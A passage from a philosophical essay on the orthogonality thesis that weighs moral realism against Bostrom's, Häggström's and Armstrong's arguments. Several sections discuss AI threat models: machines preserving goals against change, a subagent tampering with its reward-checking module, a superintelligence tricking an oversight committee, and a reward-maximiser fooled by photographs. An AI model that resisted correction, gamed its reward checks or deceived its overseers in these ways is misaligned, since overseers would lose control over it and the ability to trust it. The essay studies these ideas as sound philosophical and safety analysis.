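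Yudkowsky doesn't rely on step 2. In his essay on Read the Sequences, he denies only that objectivity can rest on universal assent. This rules out some theories of objectivity but not robust moral realism, because a realist who thinks that killing would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it doesn't claim that everyone could be persuaded.

The comparison with mathematics gives moral realism no positive support, however. One commenter under Hallquist's post caricatured it as the argument that nobody can justify induction, modus ponens or moral beliefs, so moral beliefs are objectively true. That would be a terrible argument, and it would work equally well for astrology. The commenter's opponent answered that he was only rebutting one argument against realism, which seems to be all the comparison can do.

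### Minds that can function

Other commenters thought Hallquist had missed what bothers people. One wrote that nobody minds failing to persuade a rock, and that the interesting question is which arguments would persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The commenter expected all such minds to accept relativity and quantum mechanics eventually, but didn't expect a sane and intelligent machine that wants only paperclips to start valuing life or justice.

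This depends on what "sane" means. If it just means using modus ponens and induction, then every sane mind accepts them by definition. One commenter suggested that a sane mind is one that tends to draw true conclusions from many kinds of evidence. That isn't circular, but another commenter asked whether a paperclip maximiser, which draws no true conclusions about morality, would then count as insufficiently sane. The reply was that the maximiser knows what is moral and doesn't care. So to use this definition, we would first have to settle whether there are moral truths and whether the maximiser has missed any.

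Another proposal in the thread avoids mentioning truth. Its author imagined a mind that doesn't want to die, believes that a certain poison would kill it, and concludes that it should drink the poison. Because such a mind would soon cease to exist, the author considered only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment, meaning that they tend to get what they want more often than they would if they didn't want it. The author thought that some arguments would compel all of these minds, "at least in math and maybe elsewhere".

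To try this test on the minds described so far, suppose a thirsty mind has visited each of two wells 50 times. One had water every time and the other never did, and both will go on as before. The mind walks to whichever well it thinks is more likely to have water.

| How the mind predicts | Chance it gives the full well | Chance it gives the dry well | How often it finds water |
|---|---|---|---|
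| Laplace's rule | 51/52 | 1/52 | every time |
| Reversed rule | 1/52 | 51/52 | never |
| Never learns | 1/2 | 1/2 | half the time, by luck |

A mind that didn't care about water and wandered to a well at random would find some half the time. The reversed mind would find water more often if it didn't want any, and each wasted trip makes it more confident that the dry well will have water (52/53 after the next one). The mind that never learns does no better by wanting water. Wanting water helps only the mind that follows Laplace's rule, and the same would hold for almost any goal that requires finding something again. Modus ponens is at least as hard to do without, since a mind that can't infer "this will kill me" from "this is poison" and "poison kills" can't use what it knows to stay alive.

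But the restriction restores general habits of reasoning, not every argument that relies on them. A mind could do arithmetic as well as anyone, yet never accept that 7,919 is a prime number, and it would almost certainly get what it wants as often as we do. So would a creationist who believes in evidence on every other subject. Another commenter noted that a mind can even benefit from refusing to be persuaded, as people do when they ignore unpopular truths to stay popular. Someone doubted that any mind could ignore modus ponens and still function, and the reply was that it might ignore it in some situations and not in others. Strictly, then, a functioning mind could reject any one argument if the blind spot were small enough.

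Moral arguments don't seem to regain even this much. The machine that kills everyone in the building to make more paperclips gets more paperclips, so it passes the test. The person who proposed the test admitted to not seeing how it could lead to any interesting conclusion about morality. Another commenter thought that agents would need some morality if they lived in a society, could hurt or please one another, and had to share limited resources. The objection was that this holds only for agents about as powerful as an ordinary citizen, and that a much stronger one might do better by enslaving the rest. Even among equals, an agent would have this reason to keep its bargains only while others could punish it for breaking them, whereas most people think killing is wrong even when the killer can get away with it.

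Induction and morality differ in a way that matters for predicting what machines will do. If a machine is very capable, we can infer that it is good at induction, because it would otherwise fail at nearly everything. We can't infer in the same way that moral arguments move it, although Railton's suggestion that the two kinds of learning depend on each other would give us some other reason to expect that they do.

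### Usefulness and truth

A moral realist can accept all of this and say it has no bearing on whether moral claims are true. The wells test measures how useful a way of thinking is to the thinker, which is a poor guide to truth. For example, 7,919 is prime even though knowing this is of no use to most of us.

The obvious retort is that elementary arithmetic is useful *because* it is true. The philosopher Richard Joyce has argued that we can't see how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 would have helped our ancestors to reproduce unless we assume that 1 + 1 really is 2. Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, replies with a case about lions. One creature believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and another believes that 1 + 1 = 0. With one lion to the left of the bushes and one to the right, the second creature is more likely to walk out and get eaten. But the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 is about numbers, and numbers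 don't eat anyone. What explains the death is a truth of logic about lions. If we write $Lx$ for "$x$ is a lion to the left", $Rx$ for "$x$ is a lion to the right" and $\exists!x$ for "there is exactly one $x$", it is roughly this:

$$\big(\exists!x\,Lx \wedge \exists!x\,Rx \wedge \neg\exists x\,(Lx \wedge Rx)\big) \rightarrow \exists x\,\exists y\,\big(x \neq y \wedge \forall z\,((Lz \vee Rz) \leftrightarrow (z = x \vee z = y))\big)$$

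The formula means that if there is exactly one lion on each side and no lion is on both, there are exactly two lions. It doesn't refer to a number. Critics object that a truth about lions can't explain why the same belief also helps with cliffs and everything else. Clarke-Doane answers that more general logical principles could explain this, though he grants that our knowledge of some of them may be as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic.

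If Clarke-Doane is right, we can explain why arithmetical beliefs are useful without assuming that there are facts about numbers. Philosophers often dismiss moral beliefs by arguing that evolution would have given them to us whether or not they were true. Clarke-Doane concludes that if this argument undermines our moral beliefs, it undermines our mathematical ones too.

I would not count this as a draw, though.

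The explanation of the creature's death still relies on a truth about how many lions there are, and it isn't clear what truth would play the same role for moral beliefs. *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (Clarke-Doane, 2024) quotes the philosopher Gilbert Harman's version of this worry, that scientists use mathematical principles to explain what they observe but never seem to need moral ones. Harman's point is a serious challenge to moral realism, and it doesn't depend on what any possible mind would accept.

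Clarke-Doane thinks that mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident, provable or supported by observation than moral ones. But he denies that realism must be true of both subjects or neither. Euclid's parallel postulate holds in some geometries and fails in others, so two pure mathematicians who seem to disagree about it can both be right, each about a different geometry. He thinks we can treat many mathematical disputes this way. We can't treat the question of whether to kill the people in the building this way, because whoever is asking must either kill them or not. In that sense practical questions are more objective than mathematical ones. He argues, however, that we can explain their objectivity only by supposing that they aren't questions about facts, so it doesn't support moral realism.

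Realists therefore still have to explain how anyone comes to know moral facts, and what mistake a mind makes if it ignores them and gets everything it wants. Their opponents need a better premise than the existence of unpersuaded minds. They could use Harman's, or claim that a moral truth, unlike a truth about prime numbers, would have to give every rational mind a reason to act. Many moral rationalists accept that claim and think that moral truths do give every rational mind such a reason.

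## Does Bostrom's definition of intelligence settle the question in advance?

Many moral rationalists would say that any fully rational mind has a reason to spare the people in the building, and Bostrom does not dispute this. His orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, which he defines roughly as instrumental rationality, and a machine could have a great deal of that without being fully rational. Some critics think he makes the thesis true by definition. They are partly right, because his definition lets a machine count as intelligent whatever its goals are. But the thesis claims that such a machine is possible, and a definition can't show that.

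### Two axes

Bostrom starts with our habit of expecting human motives in things that aren't human. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky: old science-fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive, because her attractiveness seemed a fact about her. We easily make this mistake because the minds we know best are all as alike as Arendt's and Hill's. An alien would at least have evolved, so we could guess that it cared about food, injury or its young. An AI need not care about any of these, and Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build one that wants only to calculate the digits of pi than one with human values.

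He then asks us to imagine a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. His thesis is that agents could occupy more or less any point. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A goal also has to guide an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal, and this may take some processing power. Bostrom also allows for Armstrong's case of an agent that wants to become less capable.

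The philosopher John Danaher notes in a blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), that Bostrom never argues directly that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Bostrom answers objections instead, presumably hoping that the thesis will seem more plausible if it survives them. Danaher also reasonably asks why some goals couldn't be impossible for a very intelligent mind, if others are too complicated for a simple one. The graph doesn't answer this, because we can draw two axes without knowing that every point between them is possible. If we plotted animals by their weight and by how far they can fly, for example, the corner for heavy long-distance fliers would be empty.

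### Beliefs that motivate

The most obvious reason to expect that no superintelligence could have immoral goals is the argument from moral realism and internalism, on which a superintelligence would know the moral truths and be moved by them. Danaher gives a graded version, in which a more intelligent agent has more accurate moral beliefs and is less likely to have goals that those beliefs forbid.

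David Hume would have rejected both versions. He thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, so a machine that believed killing was wrong would also need a desire to avoid doing wrong in order to be motivated not to kill. Hume's view supports Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on it, because there are three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves.

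The machine may have other desires strong enough to override the moral belief. A smoker can believe that he ought to stop, feel some pull towards stopping and still light another cigarette. Danaher doubts that this would happen with moral beliefs, since a moral belief gives a decisive reason to act and should therefore motivate strongly. But a reason can decisively settle what the smoker should do without being enough to overcome his craving. A better objection is that Bostrom doesn't show that the overriding desire would survive an increase in intelligence. If a drug made the smoker vastly cleverer, we couldn't assume that he would still want to smoke.

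Another possibility is that the machine never acquires the motivating beliefs. Danaher wonders what "intelligence" could mean in that case, because nobody can plan well without accurate beliefs about the world. Planning does require accurate beliefs, but not about everything. A navigator has to know about tides but doesn't have to know about grammar. Even if there are moral truths, someone would have to argue that a planner needs to know them.

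Bostrom also suggests that someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it resembles a belief or a desire. This would support his thesis, he says, if people could make such a system pursue any given final goal. Danaher objects that this just restates the thesis, and he seems to be right. Natural selection produced eyes without having any beliefs, so effective search doesn't always need them. But this doesn't show that a system without beliefs could plan better than a human, let alone do so in pursuit of any goal.

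### Pain on a future Tuesday

Even an agent with no false beliefs might seem irrational because of what it wants. Bostrom takes his example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares equally about all his future pleasures and pains, except those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. During a Tuesday he minds pain as anyone would, but beforehand he would choose agony on that day over the slightest ache on any other. Parfit thought this preference irrational, though Sharon Street has since defended the man. Bostrom takes no side and says only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he might be excellent at predicting and planning.

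Danaher calls this "a dubious definitional game". He suspects that if Parfit's example works at all, it works because anyone very good at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to future Tuesdays.

To test this suspicion, suppose the man needs a tooth out and can choose between a nearly painless extraction on Wednesday and one without anaesthetic on Tuesday. On Sunday he would pay a small fee to get the Tuesday appointment. When Tuesday comes, the pain is no longer in the future, so he would pay again to move the appointment to Wednesday. He has now paid two fees for a Wednesday appointment he could have had without paying either, which does look stupid.

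But he could foresee all this on Sunday and make the Tuesday appointment impossible to cancel. He would then be planning very well for something terrible, and his predictions would all be correct, including that he would scream. He would be a bad planner if he were trying to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, but he isn't. Bostrom makes a related point about agents with inconsistent probabilities. A clever bookmaker could take their money, but agents who don't expect to meet one have little reason to correct the inconsistency.

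The case therefore supports a distinction between odd preferences and poor planning, which Bostrom also relies on when he turns to morality. Even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully comprehended them, he says, an agent might be impeccable at instrumental reasoning and still lack "some other faculty" that full rationality, or full comprehension of those facts, requires. He focuses on intelligence because he wants to know what powerful systems would do, and a system could fail many philosophical tests of rationality and still have an enormous effect on the world.

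This concedes a lot to the rationalist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), some philosophers have argued that taking suitable means to our ends is all there is to practical rationality, a view that seems to threaten morality's authority over rational agents. Bostrom doesn't need that view. If rationality includes more than instrumental skill, he can say his machine lacks the rest.

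But he does need it to be possible to have the skill without the rest. Suppose we define a good swimmer as someone who can cross a lake quickly. The definition doesn't mention lungs, but it doesn't follow that someone with very weak lungs could be a good swimmer. In the same way, a definition of intelligence that leaves out moral understanding doesn't settle whether a mind without moral understanding could predict and plan better than we do. The dentist example doesn't answer this part of Danaher's complaint.

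### The general and the foot soldier

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more precise version of the complaint. They think that the usual argument for expecting a catastrophe from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. General intelligence is the human kind, or more of it, and it includes the ability to reflect on one's own goals. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching goals that are already given. If we mark the two senses with $g$ and $i$, the argument is roughly this:

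- Premise 1: AI with superhuman intelligence$_g$ is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2: Any level of intelligence$_i$ can go with any goals.
- Conclusion: AI with superhuman intelligence$_{g,i}$ could end human existence.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises on this reading but deny that the conclusion follows. General intelligence plausibly includes the instrumental kind, but that doesn't make the inference valid. For example, someone can have any amount of leg strength and still be unable to swim. We can't infer that the same is true of all-round athletic ability, even though it includes leg strength.

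Müller and Cannon then try reading both premises as claims about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them, and someone who had grown up caring only about counting sand might come to doubt that it was worth doing. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine far more intelligent than us couldn't do the same, and they think the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments to remain credible.

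Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaGo already play board games better than any human, but they endanger nobody because they evaluate only moves on the board. Müller and Cannon contrast them with a chess computer imagined by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. It works out that it would win more games with more computing power and electricity, and that killing all the humans might be the safest way to get these resources. To work this out, it has to reason about more than chess moves.

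Müller and Cannon compare the two programs to soldiers. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that only a machine like the general would threaten humanity, and that it would be arbitrary to suppose that such a machine stops short of reflecting on its own goals. They imagine a system called AlphaGo+++, which is supposed to be able to think that it could win at Go by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but apparently not that a win by superior play would be more honourable, or that some things matter more than Go.

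But the general is a strange example, because she gives up the battle in order to win the war. She could be brilliant at deciding which battles matter without ever asking whether her side deserves to win, and her enemies would have just as much reason to fear her. Omohundro's computer would seek electricity in order to play chess, and Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change their intermediate goals all the time as they learn more. So there may be a line between the reflection that makes a machine dangerous and the reflection that might make it good, and that line isn't obviously arbitrary.

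### Being able to change a goal and wanting to

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the argument for catastrophe needs only instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since by definition it can do whatever we can. He thinks it might sometimes do so, though how often may depend on its design. He also accepts that it could change its goals and would then act on the new ones. But he expects it to change them rarely or never, except in some unusual situations.

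Häggström deals with AlphaGo+++ by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a system: the system can consider whether the thought is true, or it can conclude that the thought is true. Every thought on Müller and Cannon's list is accessible to a superintelligence in the first sense. More intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the second sense, because intelligent systems are better at avoiding false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. One thought on the list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. This is false if "utility" means whatever the system wants and the system wants only to win at Go.

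It seems unlikely that Müller and Cannon meant "utility" in that sense, and Häggström anticipates the objection. He considers replacing "utility" with some moral standard, such as the Ten Commandments or the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world. The machine could agree that killing everyone would be very bad by either standard and still go ahead, because it cares about Go.

Dung says more directly that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be the best in the world at writing ethics papers and able to reconsider its goals, yet have no motive to follow the papers' recommendations or change those goals. Similarly, a chess grandmaster could easily find and play the worst move, but she has no motive to do so because she wants to win.

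This reply also means that defenders of the thesis don't need to assume, as Müller and Cannon think they might, that any goal is as good as any other and so nobody can reflect on goals at all. Arbital's page on orthogonality explicitly denies that the thesis implies moral relativism. A machine could correctly believe that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and still keep making paperclips.

Müller and Cannon also consider whether a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They say this would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary, and they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. But a machine with no *moral* motivation might still be strongly motivated to make paperclips. Such a machine would be an example of what defenders of the thesis say is possible.

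### Gandhi and the murder pill

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would usually have a reason not to change its final goals, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. He calls this goal-content integrity. The usual illustration is Gandhi. The LessWrong user erratio imagines a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi but leave his other values as they were. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want his future self to do things that he objects to now. We couldn't change his mind by pointing out that he would feel fine about the murders afterwards.

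Häggström applies the same reasoning to a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and is wondering whether it should care about ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals, it needs a standard, and its standard is how many paperclips each goal would lead to. By that standard, the goal of making paperclips is nearly always better.

In each of the exceptions, changing its goals serves the goals the agent already has. erratio asks whether Gandhi should take the pill if he were the only person who could kill a researcher who was about to complete a dangerous AI. Perhaps he should, if what he most wants is for as few people as possible to come to harm. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will maintain a heap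 of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser agrees at once, for the sake of the paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments so that others will trust it, or drop a goal that takes more resources to store than it is worth. It might also have a final goal of becoming more compassionate.

All of this assumes that the agent judges the future by the goals it has now. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of goal preservation distinguishes this from judging each future moment by whatever goal the agent will have then. If $s_t$ is the state of the world on day $t$ and $V_t$ scores that state by the goal the agent has on day $t$, then over ten days the two rules are

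$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} V_1(s_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{10} V_t(s_t).$$

Suppose that a machine makes 10 paperclips a day for as long as it wants paperclips, and that on the first evening it may change its goal. It could start wanting cakes, in which case it would bake 5 a day. Or it could start wanting there to be sand on a certain beach, which already has a million grains. If each paperclip made, cake baked or grain of sand present counts for one point a day, the scores are:

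| Choice on the first evening | Scored by the present goal | Scored by each day's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep wanting paperclips | 100 | 100 |
| Switch to cakes | 10 | 55 |
| Switch to sand | 10 | 9,000,010 |

Only the rule that uses the present goal makes the machine resist the change. As the commenter says, an agent that used the other rule would want to switch immediately to a goal that is very easy to achieve. Neither rule leads the machine towards a *better* goal, so the moral optimist's case is no stronger if machines turn out to use the other rule.

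Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler go further in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality never forbids an agent to abandon a goal. While the agent has the goal, it can take the right means to it, and once the goal is gone, it no longer needs those means. So the agent can abandon the goal without ever failing to pursue a goal it has.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She knows this and doesn't press it. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is knowingly choosing not to get one.

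The critic seems to be right about Marian, but not about every goal. I want to eat when I'm hungry, but taking a pill that stopped me getting hungry wouldn't frustrate that desire. A mother who wants her child to be safe would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about the child, because she wants the child to be safe whether or not she goes on caring. Bostrom's argument works for agents with goals like the mother's. His thesis requires such agents to be possible, and they clearly are. Southan, Ward and Semler also don't claim that machines *will* abandon their goals, let alone for moral ones.

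### Must a motive come from an existing goal?

The replies to Müller and Cannon assume something that a rationalist might deny. Dung writes that defenders of the thesis reason that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the system already has. Hume would have agreed, but Bostrom meant his thesis to hold even if Hume was wrong. If a belief can create a motive by itself, the new motive need not serve any earlier goal.

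People also seem to be counterexamples, since they often change their final goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. He adds that training may fix an AI's goals independently of its reasoning. The suggestion about drives fits badly with Bostrom's use of "final goal". Bostrom says that someone who doesn't much like children might willingly change a final goal by deciding to have a child, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake. He thinks such a person may have had a further goal all along, such as becoming someone who cares about another person in that way.

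Häggström says something similar about machines. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

The trouble with this answer is that we could give it whatever the machine did. Even if every superintelligence ever built gave up its original goal on hearing a good moral argument, we could still say that each had been looking for something worthier from the start. The claim that only existing goals motivate would then be irrefutable, but only because it ruled nothing out. Häggström acknowledges that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable final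 goal of making paperclips. That might be false if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and then have to act on. He calls this combination of views the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and he concludes that it reduces the risk from AI without eliminating it.

Goal-content integrity can't settle this either, because it is about what an agent would choose. Gandhi can refuse the pill because someone offers it to him. If learning a moral truth were enough to change a mind's motives, the mind would have no offer to refuse. It might try to protect its goals by avoiding the subject, like a man who won't watch films about slaughterhouses because he suspects he would stop eating meat. But this works only if the mind can do without the knowledge.

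Suppose that there are moral truths and that anyone who grasps them is moved to act on them. A machine that meant to turn everyone into paperclips would have to predict how people would try to stop it. People's behaviour depends on their morals, so to predict it well the machine would have to learn about morality, and it would then no longer want to go through with the plan. If this is right, a large region of Bostrom's graph, where great intelligence is combined with goals that harm human beings, is empty with a few exceptions, such as machines whose plans nobody noticed until it was too late, or machines so powerful that it didn't matter what people did.

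The weak step in the objection is from knowing people's morals to knowing moral truths. Without believing in astrology, I can predict that an astrologer will put off signing a contract until Mercury is out of retrograde. Likewise, a machine could predict that people would fight to save their children because they think it right, and the machine would need no view about whether it *is* right. The objection works only if knowing what people believe about morality brings with it the kind of moral knowledge that motivates, and that claim needs an argument.

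The graph might also be partly empty in other ways. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, imagines a superintelligence's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the machine revises it. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but in only one place if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. There could also be several places where it might settle, some much better for us than others, and designers would then have to give the machine an initial goal near a good one.

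Bostrom's definition doesn't settle which of these pictures is correct. His argument requires at least one possible mind that plans superbly, scores every plan by the number of paperclips it would produce, and keeps scoring plans that way whatever it learns. The most direct way to show that such a mind is possible is to describe how someone might build it.

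## Can a capable agent be built with any goal?

Armstrong describes several ways to build such a mind. In the most convincing one, a superhuman predictor works out what each action would lead to, and a separate part, which holds the goal, picks an action. Nothing in this design seems to require the goal to be good. It is harder to say whether a system divided like this would be as capable as an undivided one.

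### The restricted thesis

Armstrong's thesis is that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goals, except goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. By intelligence he means efficiency at achieving goals in varied situations. He informally defines an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if a machine ends up making ice cream wherever we put it, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals.

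Armstrong's exclusion of goals about intelligence covers some indirect cases, such as wanting to impress people who want the agent to be much less efficient, or wanting to prove the Gödel statement of the cleverer being the agent could become. A consistent system of reasoning can't prove its own Gödel statement, so an agent that became that being could no longer prove it. His exclusion of complex goals rules out a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that the agent needs twenty years to check. He does allow impossible goals, such as disproving modus ponens within classical logic. An agent with that goal would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

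A commenter under Armstrong's draft pointed out that if a goal is a ranking of all possible states of the world, there are uncountably many goals, and no language could express more than a tiny fraction of them. The commenter suggested that the real claim is that if an agent with some goal is possible, a much more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This version seems clearer, and it is the one moral optimists deny.

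Armstrong deliberately ignores the literature on moral realism. Philosophers disagree about what the view means and whether it is true, and nobody can currently settle the matter by observation, while his question about which motivations people could program is mainly empirical. He also hopes that studying machines will help the philosophers. We don't expect a cruise missile to refuse to detonate because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. But he can't separate the two subjects entirely, because if knowing a moral truth were enough to change a machine's motives, that would limit what people could build. His constructions therefore have to make it implausible that such knowledge would be enough.

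### Ideal agents and ideal designers

Armstrong begins with AIXI, Hutter's agent with infinite computing power. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its environment works and how its actions earn rewards, and it gives simpler hypotheses exponentially more probability. It then acts to maximise its expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's starting probabilities. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that a bad choice of starting probabilities can stop AIXI from ever settling on the best actions. Armstrong's point is that AIXI works the same way whether we reward it for saving lives, making paperclips or anything else.

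This assumes that a reward signal can stand in for a goal. The draft made the stronger claim that AIXI could maximise any utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. A commenter objected that AIXI can only maximise something about its own sensory data. If its reward came from a camera that counted paperclips, showing the camera a photograph of a heap of paperclips would earn as much reward as showing it a real heap. Armstrong thanked the commenter for the correction, and the published paper refers to reward signals instead.

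Later work has removed the need for rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a version of AIXI that maximises a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. The function has to be continuous, or there may be no best way to act. For example, suppose an agent can open a box once and gets $1 - 1/t$ points if it does so on day $t$. It gets half a point on day 2 and 0.99 points on day 100, so it always does better to wait another day, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. The utility of this version of AIXI still depends only on what it does and observes. AIXI therefore shows that ideal ability can go with a huge range of goals about an agent's own experience, but it doesn't show the same for goals about things the agent never observes, such as paperclips it never sees.

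Armstrong's other ideal agent avoids this problem. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that knows the laws of physics and can calculate the probable future. It advises an obedient agent with a measurable goal inside the universe. Neither this pair nor AIXI could exist in our world, so he imagines an AIXI-like agent designing something that could. If the designer wanted paperclips, it would design whichever feasible agent was best at making them. The designer can be impossible because whether a design works doesn't depend on who made it.

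The argument assumes that a designer could succeed in building a capable agent with any goal. An ideal engineer could design the fastest possible aeroplane made of wet cardboard, and it would still be slow. Similarly, the best feasible agent with a certain goal might not be very intelligent. Armstrong replies that anyone who thinks so must believe there is a goal that no efficient algorithm could have, or acquire through training or evolutionary pressure. They must also believe that a highly motivated society with a million years and vast resources could not design an efficient algorithm with that goal, and that a society that pursued the goal itself would also fail.

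He thinks the claim about societies achieving the goal contradicts everything we know about human nature. We can imagine people making paperclips on a vast scale if a powerful being threatened to destroy them if they didn't, but they would be doing it to stay alive. The example shows that intelligent beings can pursue almost anything as a means, which nobody denies, but Armstrong's argument requires agents that pursue it for its own sake.

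### The gun wielder and the anti-agent

One of Armstrong's constructions for human-level AI tries to turn means into ends. If someone holds a gun to your head, your final goal is to avoid being shot, but you will work at whatever the gunman wants with all your usual intelligence. Armstrong proposes putting both parties inside one AI. The "gun wielder" is a simple module that measures progress towards some goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system if there isn't enough. The rest is a human-level AI that values its own survival above all else. He compares this to employment, noting that people who only wanted a salary have organised the logistics of genocides.

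The construction requires a goal that a simple module can measure, and a subagent that can't tamper with the module. A subagent much cleverer than the module will look for a way to take control of it, or to trick it into registering that the goal has been achieved. The system's real goal may then be to make the module register success, and it would resemble AIXI with the photograph. Armstrong suggests that a humanlike subagent would come to share the module's goal, as hostages sometimes take their captors' side, and that the designers could then remove the module. This might happen, but it is a guess about psychology.

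The anti-agent is simpler, with the sole goal of thwarting one particular agent, even one that is dead or never existed. Armstrong imagines it saying "I'm still going to despoil your country", because its dead enemy would have hated that. The construction assumes that we can already build an agent that works out what someone wants, and that we can reverse the scores it gives to outcomes. If the original agent maximises $U$, the anti-agent maximises $-U$, and both need the same knowledge.

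An anti-agent built to thwart a saint would have to understand the saint's morality very well, including how it applies to new cases, or it would sometimes help by accident. Armstrong notes that vengeful people work a little like this. For example, someone who ruins an enemy by exploiting his kindness has to know what a kind man would do.

### The Oracle

Armstrong thinks his thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligence, because people would have to create one through some process, such as directed evolution or an AI repeatedly improving itself, and that process might be unable to produce some goals. His main answer is the Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world, including what would happen if they made a certain decision. If we could build one, we could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal G. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle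 what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best achieved G. The combined system would be a superintelligence with goal G, so anyone who thinks no superintelligence could have G must also think nobody could build an Oracle.

We can write the system's rule as

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o).$$

Here $a$ is an action and $o$ is an outcome. The Oracle supplies $P(o \mid a)$, the probability of the outcome if the system takes the action, and the goal module supplies $U(o)$, the outcome's score. For each action, the system multiplies every outcome's score by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total, $a^{*}$.

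Suppose the Oracle is certain about the results of three actions, and we also ask it how many of 100 ethicists would approve of each.

| Action | Paperclips made | Lives saved | Ethicists who would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 95 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 40 |

A module that scores one point per paperclip picks A, and one that scores one point per life picks B. A module that counts a paperclip and a life equally scores A, B and C at 10, 10 and 11, so it picks C. All three use the same predictions, and changing the module doesn't make the Oracle less accurate.

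The paperclip module does not use the last column. The system can predict exactly how many ethicists would object to A, and probably what each would write, but its rule gives those predictions no weight. Even adding a column that lists which action is *morally right* would not change which action the rule selects.

The ethicists' opinions can still matter to this system if they affect how many paperclips it can make. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ethicists would get the factory closed before A had produced anything. The expected number of paperclips from A is then $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$, and the system still picks A. If the chance is 50%, A's expected number falls to 5 and the system switches to C, which nobody would try to stop. It now saves five lives, but only because C has the highest expected number of paperclips.

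The construction assumes that somebody thinks of the right actions to ask about. A plan with 20 steps and 10 options at each step has $10^{20}$ versions, and a human-level AI asking a million questions a second would need about three million years to ask about them all. It could instead ask the Oracle which plan would lead to the most paperclips, but that requires the bigger assumption that the Oracle can search for good plans as well as predict their results. But Armstrong points out that any superintelligence must be able to design actions, predict their consequences and choose among them. Those who expect superintelligences to share a morality must claim that this general skill works only for certain goals, and that a system would lose it if its goals changed.

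### The committee

In Armstrong's last main construction, a large committee of human-level AIs, all dedicated to goal G, checks everything a superintelligence does. This doesn't require the superintelligence to answer questions honestly. Armstrong says that to deny this could work, we have to believe the superintelligence could always trick the committee, however careful the committee was. He grants that a vastly superhuman AI might manage this, so the argument extends his thesis only to moderately superintelligent AIs.

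Armstrong also seems to need more than a committee that can't be tricked. A committee with a veto can stop a superintelligence from working against G, but it can't make the superintelligence think of good ways to achieve G. That takes a reward or a threat, like the gun wielder's threat. One of Armstrong's smaller tricks might supply the reward. A moral AI that loves humans might pursue most goals for a day in return for something good enough afterwards. If its owners switched it off that evening and started a fresh copy the next morning, they would get the work without ever giving the reward. For people who think that AIs converge on the same motives above some level of intelligence, Armstrong suggests linking together many AIs just below that level.

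### Convergence and incompleteness

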